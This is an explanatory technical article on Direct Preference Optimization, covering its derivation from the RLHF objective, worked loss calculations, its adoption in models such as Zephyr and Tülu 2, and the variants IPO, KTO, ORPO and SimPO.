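# Variants of Direct Preference Optimization and How Much Leading AI Labs Used Them

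## How preference training works and what DPO simplified

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". A group at Stanford University published it in May 2023. Until then, learning from such judgements had usually meant training a second neural network to score answers, then running reinforcement learning against its scores. DPO replaces both steps with training on a single loss function, a formula whose value the training procedure reduces. Researchers then published many modified versions, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, while the leading AI companies moved towards reinforcement learning on freshly generated answers.

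### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its developer adjusts its parameters on a large body of text until its predictions are accurate. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer.

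At this point the model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make it follow instructions and behave as wanted. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT alone can change a model a great deal. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper on the Tülu 2 family of open models, reports that fine-tuning without any preference data raised the score of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 12.0 to 34.0 on GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems.

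But SFT needs somebody to produce good answers, and it gives the model only examples to copy, with none to avoid. Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this as the reason researchers turned to preference data. The basic unit of this data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt $x$ and two answers. A person, or another model acting as judge, has marked one answer as chosen, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. The subscripts stand for winner and loser.

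### Turning comparisons into a reward

A pair says which answer won and nothing about by how much. To get numbers out of comparisons, the field borrows a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

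$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

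In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. They train it to make the observed choices likely by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A policy that chases the score without restraint causes trouble. The reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones in its training data, and a policy can wander off to strange answers that happen to score well. So RLHF adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start, usually the SFT model. The full objective is

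$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

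### The PPO loop of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known early use of this recipe on a general assistant. The result was InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the example answers for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters, predicted the preferences of the labellers who produced its training data 72.4% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. For labellers whose rankings were not in the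 training data, its accuracy was 69.6%.

The last stage uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, in a loop:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the penalty for drift from the SFT model, with $\beta = 0.02$.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect. The gap between the actual and the expected reward tells the algorithm whether to make an answer's tokens more or less likely.
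4. PPO updates the policy, with a clip that removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one go, and the changed policy writes the next batch.

OpenAI ran this for 500 rounds, producing 256,000 answers to about 31,000 distinct prompts. No person looked at those answers during training; the reward model scored them in the labellers' place.

The loop also lowered scores on several public language benchmarks. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into PPO, with eight times as many text examples as reinforcement learning answers. Even so, labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of that improvement came from SFT, but PPO brought a clear further gain in Ouyang and colleagues' evaluations.

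PPO here is online training, meaning that the current policy generates answers that are scored during training. Offline training uses answers collected beforehand. Answers generated by the model being trained are called on-policy data. InstructGPT mixed the two modes: the human comparisons were a stored data set, mostly of answers from SFT models, while the policy trained on its own fresh output. The original form of DPO is entirely offline.

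### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and asked whether one could reach its solution without the loop. The argument takes four steps.

Start with the objective and write out the KL term as an average of log-ratios. Maximising reward minus penalty then amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x)\big], \qquad q(y\mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

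If $q$ were a probability distribution, this would be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal.

But $q$ does not sum to 1 over all answers, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This adds a constant that does not depend on the policy and leaves the optimum where it was. The best policy therefore has a closed form:

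$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimal policy gives that answer 73% with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 52% with $\beta = 1$.

This formula was known before DPO, and by itself it was of little practical help, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Write $\Delta_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer: its log-probability under a policy $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

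$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

So any policy, together with its reference model, already defines a reward, called the implicit reward. This explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The last step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model. Fitting it to the data in the usual way, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choices, gives the DPO loss:

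$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. It is the reward model's loss from before with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, calls the optimal policy and the reward model two views of one object: whoever has one of them can write down the other.

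The derivation holds under conditions, and the later disputes about DPO are mostly about these.

- Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model (or its extension to longer rankings, for which the paper gives a parallel derivation). That rules out, for instance, people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
- The reference model must give every answer a probability above zero, and $\beta$ must be positive. These are mild. Under them, Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewriting the reward as a log-ratio excludes no preference pattern that a free-standing reward model could express.
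- The closed form is the optimum over all possible policies. A real network has finitely many parameters and moves in small steps, and raising the probability of one answer shifts the probabilities of others that no pair mentions.
- The data must be informative enough to pin the rewards down. The loss touches only answers that occur in the data set, and the paper's recipe assumes that these came from the reference model.

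The last condition often fails because people want to reuse public data sets of answers written by other models. To address this, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a new reference model on the chosen answers, so that the answers in the data are at least plausible for the model.

### One pair by hand

This example uses a single preference pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's default. The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so the calculation uses its logarithm, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

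| | Reference model | Policy | Policy minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −39 | +1 |
| Rejected answer | −38 | −41 | −3 |

The reference model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. After some training, the policy makes the chosen answer $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as before and the rejected one about one-twentieth as likely. The gap between the two log-ratios is $1 - (-3) = 4$, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives a difference in implicit reward of 0.4. The sigmoid of 0.4 is 0.60, which is the policy's implied probability that a labeller would pick the chosen answer. The loss is $-\log 0.60$, or 0.51. At the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical, the gap was 0, the implied probability 0.50 and the loss 0.69.

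A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its reference, as in the RLHF objective, because a smaller change is enough to fit the same preference label equally well. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a gap of 4 gives a preference probability of 0.88. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap would have to be 20 to give the same probability.

For one pair, the gradient moves the parameters to raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. In the example, the sigmoid part has fallen from 0.50 at the start to 0.40. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training. This declining weight matters, as the paper's results for a baseline called unlikelihood training show. The baseline pushes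 the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down without reducing the weight in this way, and on summarisation it ended in text that repeated the word "when" over and over.

But the loss depends only on the gap. If the policy's log-probabilities had been −45 and −47 instead of −39 and −41, the gap would still be 4 and the loss still 0.51, even though the chosen answer would be about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. Theorists call this drop in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement, and several DPO variants are designed to prevent it.

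### What DPO removed, and what went with it

PPO in the InstructGPT style uses four networks: the policy, the frozen SFT model, the reward model and the value model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the reference model doesn't have to be loaded during training either. Because the answers are fixed, one can compute its log-probabilities for the whole data set once and store them, which halves peak memory.

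The memory saved depends on the sizes of the models. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward and value models for every policy. With the 1.3-billion policy, the four networks total 14.6 billion parameters, while DPO would need 2.6 billion, or 1.3 billion with stored log-probabilities. With the 175-billion policy, the total is 362 billion, and dropping the reward and value models saves only 12 billion. The memory case for DPO is strongest when the policy is small or when a lab wants a reward model as large as the policy. In the Stanford lecture *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) reported that a 70-billion-parameter policy plus another model of the same size could barely fit on the large slice of Google's TPU chips that his group used for PPO.

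The engineering savings were probably larger. A PPO run has to generate text during training, which is slow without special software, and keep several models in sync while it does so. It also has many more settings that can go wrong. DPO only needs to compute the log-probability of a given text, which every training program already does, and then apply about four lines of arithmetic. Existing distributed training code could run it almost unchanged.

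DPO also dropped things that some developers wanted to keep. A reward model can score answers to prompts for which nobody has collected preferences, such as OpenAI's 31,000 PPO prompts, but DPO as published learns only from prompts with labelled pairs. The policy also gets no feedback on its current outputs. The pairs show mistakes that some model made before training began, and these resemble the policy's own mistakes less as the policy changes. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, an early December 2023 issue of Lambert's newsletter, says that the leading RLHF labs train their reward models separately from their policies, which DPO does not allow. It lists whether that separation matters for stable training at scale as an open question. Online DPO applies the same loss to fresh pairs generated from the current policy, but it requires sampling and a judge again.

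### How DPO caught on

DPO was not quite the first method of its kind. Earlier the same month, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, presented a way to train directly on human preferences, developed at Google. Its loss has two parts, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out as a ranking term with a margin $\delta$ and an ordinary SFT term. For a pair it looks like this:

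$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The ranking part is zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by at least $\delta$. The SFT part, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the policy close to good example answers $y_{\text{target}}$; DPO uses the frozen reference model for this instead. Zhao and colleagues could use feedback on another model's answers, and on a summarisation task they found that the method was competitive with PPO, was simpler and took less compute. Yet it did not catch on, which Lambert attributes to a combination of factors without separating them. One difference is that DPO came with a proof that it solves the standard RLHF problem, whereas the margin in SLiC-HF is a setting to tune.

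The DPO paper's results were encouraging, but no model it tested had more than 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat the human-written reference 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. For dialogue, the team tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat the base model. They instead compared DPO with a "best of 128" baseline, which draws 128 answers and uses a reward model to pick one, so the comparison with PPO on dialogue is indirect. Such difficulties were common in open research in the spring of 2023, when, as Lambert recalls, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF at all and most open "aligned" models had no alignment training beyond SFT.

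For some months after that, little happened because people had the loss function but not the data or settings to train a strong chat model with it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was the hardest setting to get right. InstructGPT's smaller SFT models had used a learning rate of about $10^{-5}$, but DPO needed something near $5\times10^{-7}$, around twenty times lower. The original paper's default, $10^{-6}$, was already close to that, but researchers were slow to take such low values seriously. Interconnects cites an Nvidia comparison in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO, and notes that the DPO runs used $9\times10^{-6}$, far above what had worked elsewhere.

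The change came in October 2023 with Zephyr-β, a chat model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets. Its developers started from Mistral 7B, an open French model, and ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a new collection of answers from various models with ratings by GPT-4. Lambert calls Zephyr-β the first model to "make a splash with DPO" and credits its developers with discovering the low learning rates that became standard. The model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades replies in short conversations. *Zephyr* (2023) includes a sample that gives some idea of how the preference data changed the model's manner. When told "I want you to roast me", the SFT version replies with insults about the user's taste in music and burnt chicken, while the DPO version offers "constructive criticism" and suggests working on communication skills, which is polite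 but not what the user asked for.

A month later, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2 and applied DPO to its 70-billion-parameter version, which was more than ten times the size of any model in the original paper. It scored 7.89 on MT-Bench. This resolved doubts about whether the method would work at scale. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024.

The results from Zephyr and Tülu 2 did not settle whether DPO was better than reinforcement learning. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model released within weeks of Tülu 2, used an online method related to PPO and scored 8.09. Its developers had also tried DPO and seen no significant improvement, which they put down to their starting model having already gone through another kind of offline preference training. The three models had different starting points and training data, so their scores cannot rank the algorithms. In Interconnects,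 Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, attributes the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and the search for good settings, not to the optimiser, and supposes it was partly chance that the breakthrough models used DPO. By the time he wrote this, Hugging Face's training library and the original DPO code both included IPO, one of the first variants, and early tests had found it very similar to DPO.

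## How IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change the DPO loss

The four best-known variants of DPO change different parts of its loss. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$, where $g = \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. IPO keeps $g$ but replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance. KTO separates the two log-ratios so it can learn from single answers instead of pairs. ORPO and SimPO remove the reference model and use average log-probabilities per token, and ORPO also combines preference training with SFT.

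The pair worked by hand above shows how these changes affect the numbers. The ORPO and SimPO losses depend on answer length, so we assume that the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 25.

| | Tokens | Reference model: total (per token) | Policy: total (per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 20 | −40 (−2.00) | −39 (−1.95) |
| Rejected answer | 25 | −38 (−1.52) | −41 (−1.64) |

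The gap $g$ is 4, as before, and the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.51.

### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They first posted the paper in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper.

The IPO paper argues that DPO can end up ignoring its reference model. If one answer beats another every time, the Bradley–Terry model can only express this with an infinite difference in reward, so the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$ keeps falling however large $g$ gets. The policy that minimizes the loss gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Preference data often looks this one-sided even when opinion is divided, because each pair has so few labels. If 80% of people would pick answer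 A, three raters will all pick it about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

RLHF has the same weakness in theory. In practice, the reward model never gives infinite scores, and its developers usually regularise it, so the policy stays closer to the reference. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this unintended protection. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping also reduces the problem.

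Their remedy starts from a different objective. Instead of a reward, the policy maximises its win rate, meaning the probability that its answer beats one drawn from the policy that produced the data, minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$. This $\tau$ does the job of $\beta$ in DPO. RLHF and DPO are equivalent to maximising the log-odds of winning, which grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, whereas IPO uses the probability as it is. (Hence "identity": the paper has a general formula with a free choice of function, and IPO chooses the function that changes nothing.)

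The loss follows in three steps.

1. At the optimum, the gap between two answers equals the difference in their win rates divided by $\tau$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed $1/\tau$.
2. Nobody knows the true win rates, but one can put the recorded label in their place, 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues prove that, averaged over the data, this changes the squared error only by a constant.
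3. Each pair counts twice, once in the order winner–loser with target $1/\tau$ and once reversed with target 0. Adding the two squared errors gives a single one whose target lies halfway between.

The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\big(g - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2\Big]$$

The original has an extra factor $\tau$ in front, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. Later papers scale the gap differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* multiplies it by a regularisation weight and sets the target for the scaled gap at 1/2, which is equivalent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets that target at 1, which doubles the gap for the same weight. A value of $\tau$ or $\beta$ copied from one paper into another's code can therefore be off by a factor of two.

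IPO needs the same data as DPO, the same reference model and one setting. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5. This is how the two losses behave as training widens the gap:

| Gap $g$ | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| IPO loss (target 5) | 25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 225 |

Increasing the gap from 5 to 20 lowers the DPO loss. Under IPO, the same increase produces a much higher loss than leaving the pair untouched, and the gradient pushes the policy back toward a smaller gap.

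All the evidence in the paper comes from toy problems. In one, the reference policy gives two answers 50% each and the first always wins. DPO moves to 100% for that answer at any $\tau$, while IPO's best policy gives it 99% at $\tau = 0.1$, 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 51% at $\tau = 10$. Another has four answers. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth, and the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$, DPO favours the first answer and IPO the fourth. Azar and colleagues call such experiments sufficient to prove that IPO suits sampled preferences better, but they leave language models to future work. A language model trained for a few passes at a tiny learning rate is very different from a three-parameter policy trained to convergence.

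*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for giving every pair the same target gap. IPO pushes the gap up to the target even when the two answers are nearly as good as each other and the gap should be small, and it holds the gap down when one answer is clearly better. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers but not how far each drifts from the reference. IPO therefore does nothing specific to prevent likelihood displacement.

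Reaching the target doesn't guarantee the right order either. In the worked pair, the reference model put the rejected answer ahead by 2, so reaching the target gap of 5 leaves the chosen answer ahead by 3. If the reference model had put the rejected answer ahead by 8, the IPO loss would reach zero with the chosen answer still 3 behind. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference model's error exceeds $1/(2\tau)$.

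### KTO: single answers marked good or bad

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University and Contextual AI, addresses a more practical problem. DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which are scarce and expensive to collect, while users often give a thumbs up or down to a single answer.

They had reason to think this weaker signal might be enough. In a preliminary experiment, they ran an offline version of PPO without a reward model, giving every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. It performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama, but it was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

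Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, feel each further gain or loss less strongly, and mind losses more than gains of the same size. KTO applies this to answers, with the log-ratio $\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ as the outcome. The loss for one example is

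$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the sigmoid flattens. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the policy has drifted on average. If the policy makes everything in its new style more likely, $z_0$ rises too, and the loss on a good answer does not fall if its log-probability rises only as much as $z_0$.

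Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, a slow step that DPO avoids. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios of these pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero. When SFT has already covered the good answers and the SFT model is the reference, one can skip the estimate and set $z_0 = 0$.

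KTO treats the worked pair as two separate examples. With $z_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +1 and a loss of 0.475, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3 and a loss of 0.426. Both losses started at 0.5. If the policy had instead drifted so that $z_0 = 1$, the loss on the chosen answer would be back at 0.5, because its log-ratio would be no higher than the average.

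KTO and DPO differ most on examples that the model gets badly wrong. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so KTO learns little from an example that already fits its label very well or strongly contradicts it. A "good" answer with a log-ratio of −60 has about 1% of the influence it would have at zero, whereas DPO gives a pair with a gap of −60 nearly the maximum weight. Giving such examples little weight protects KTO against mislabelled data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may also skip difficult examples the model needs. A lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data reduce that risk.

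They also argue that DPO handles contradictory labels badly. Suppose 60% of labels prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gave B more than 58 times the probability of A, B remains more likely despite the majority's preference. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing A up. Whether that is better depends on how much one trusts the 60% majority. Azar and colleagues objected to the same unlimited push in DPO.

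KTO has more settings than DPO, and the paper gives unusually specific advice on them.

- The best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest starting at $5\times10^{-6}$.
- A $\beta$ of 0.1 works in most cases. It should be lower after SFT on the same data and up to 0.5 for a model that has already had preference training.
- The weights should balance the data, so that the good examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, that means $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

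The main claim for KTO is that it matches or beats DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it trains on the same preference pairs split into separate examples. With GPT-4 judging the answers, KTO alone beat DPO alone on the Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the two were about equal on the smaller Pythia models. Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that KTO still beat DPO on the 7-billion Llama after they discarded 90% of the good examples, and that the larger Llama models trained with KTO did as well without SFT as with it.

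KTO's most striking result is on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Starting from Zephyr's SFT model and training on UltraFeedback, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%, one point above the starting model. Keeping only one answer from each pair lowered KTO's score by only 3.5 points. But its score ranged from 43% to 54% as $\beta$ and $\lambda_D$ varied, so a good part of the lead depends on the settings. The KTO paper expects DPO to do better on pairs with few errors and few contradictions.

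### ORPO: preference training inside SFT

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), from the Korean institute KAIST, object that DPO needs SFT first and then a second copy of the model as a reference. They also found that SFT taught a model what dialogue looks like but not which dialogue is good. When they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers of a public preference data set, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

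So they put a penalty for the rejected answer into SFT. Let $P$ be the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token, which is a typical probability for one of its tokens. The odds of the answer are $o = P/(1-P)$. With the subscripts $w$ and $l$ for the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_w - \lambda\,\log\sigma(\log o_w - \log o_l)\big]$$

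The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, has the log-sigmoid form of DPO, with log-odds in place of the log-ratios. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. ORPO needs preference pairs, but no reference model or separate SFT stage.

In the worked pair, a typical token has a probability of $e^{-1.95} = 0.142$ in the chosen answer and $e^{-1.64} = 0.194$ in the rejected one. The odds are 0.166 and 0.241, and their ratio is 0.69, which makes the second term 0.90 before weighting. The SFT term is 1.95, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total is 2.04, nearly all of it from the SFT term.

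Using odds makes little difference at these probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio is −0.37 with odds and −0.31 with plain probabilities. Hong and colleagues interpret the odds as how much likelier the model is to produce an answer than not. That interpretation would fit the probability of the whole answer, but for any answer of normal length, that probability is so close to zero that the odds are almost equal to it. The two differ noticeably in ORPO only because it uses a per-token average.

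The paper reports that Mistral 7B, trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, beat Zephyr, which was trained with SFT on one data set and then DPO on another. On AlpacaEval 2, where one GPT-4 model judges answers against those of another, the ORPO version won 11.33% of comparisons and Zephyr-β won 10.99%. Training on a cleaner copy of the data raised ORPO's score to 12.20%. These differences are small, since each score has a standard error of about one point. On MT-Bench, the best ORPO model scored 7.32 and Zephyr-β scored 7.34. The results support the claim that ORPO's single training stage can match SFT followed by DPO.

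The claims of a large lead over DPO rest on weaker baselines. For Phi-2, Hong and colleagues got 0.78% from SFT plus DPO and 6.35% from ORPO. Their DPO run on Llama 2 produced text that they could not evaluate. They take this as support for ORPO, but it may equally mean that they had not found working DPO settings for these models, which other groups were also finding hard.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

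*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), from the University of Virginia and Princeton, also drops the reference model but keeps the separate SFT stage. Meng, Xia and Chen argue that DPO's training objective doesn't match how the model generates answers, because the loss rewards an increase in probability relative to a reference model that isn't used in generation. They found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs, which is no better than chance.

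Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) therefore makes that average the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and the margin $\gamma$ is a lead that the chosen answer should have. Like DPO, SimPO needs pairs. Meng and colleagues got good results with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of $\beta$ look enormous next to DPO's 0.1 only because SimPO divides by length. For a 20-token answer, $\beta = 2$ gives each token's log-probability a weight of 0.1, the same as in DPO, and for a 200-token answer the weight is 0.01.

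SimPO still ranks the worked pair in the wrong order because it compares average log-probabilities per token. The policy gives the chosen answer a higher total log-probability, −39 against −41, but the rejected answer spreads its total over more tokens, so its average is higher, at $-41/25 = -1.64$ against $-39/20 = -1.95$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ the expression inside the sigmoid is $-3.90 + 3.28 - 1 = -1.62$, and the loss is 1.80, down only a little from 2.09 at the start. To reach the margin, the chosen answer's average has to exceed the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$. If the rejected answer stayed at −41, the chosen one would have to rise from −39 to about −23. DPO already ranks the pair correctly, since both answers have moved in the right direction from a bad starting point.

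Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that DPO can be rewritten in SimPO's form, with the reference model removed from the reward and used instead to set a separate margin for each pair. For the worked pair that margin is $0.1 \times (-40 + 38) = -0.2$. It is negative because the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and DPO is lenient on such pairs. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair.

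Average log-probability only roughly reflects how a model writes. A chat model normally samples one token at a time and never compares complete answers. Whole answers are ranked by average log-probability in beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends the best, and in scoring multiple-choice tests. Meng and colleagues present the link between worse output and the mismatch between DPO's reward and average log-probability as a hypothesis. Their experiments support the loss as a whole more than they support this explanation.

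Removing length normalisation from SimPO cut a Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. These scores include a correction for length, because the judge tends to favour longer answers. Setting the margin $\gamma$ to zero instead cut the score to 16.8%. As the margin grew, the model ordered more unseen pairs correctly, but the quality of its answers rose and then fell. Ordering labelled answers more accurately evidently does not always lead to better writing.

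An earlier method, RRHF, had already compared answers by the same length-divided average, using a loss that drops to zero once the order is right, plus an SFT term. SimPO's contribution is to combine the average with the log-sigmoid and a margin, and to show that this works without an SFT term or a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues credit the small learning rate and varied data for keeping the policy near its starting point, but warn that in principle the model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

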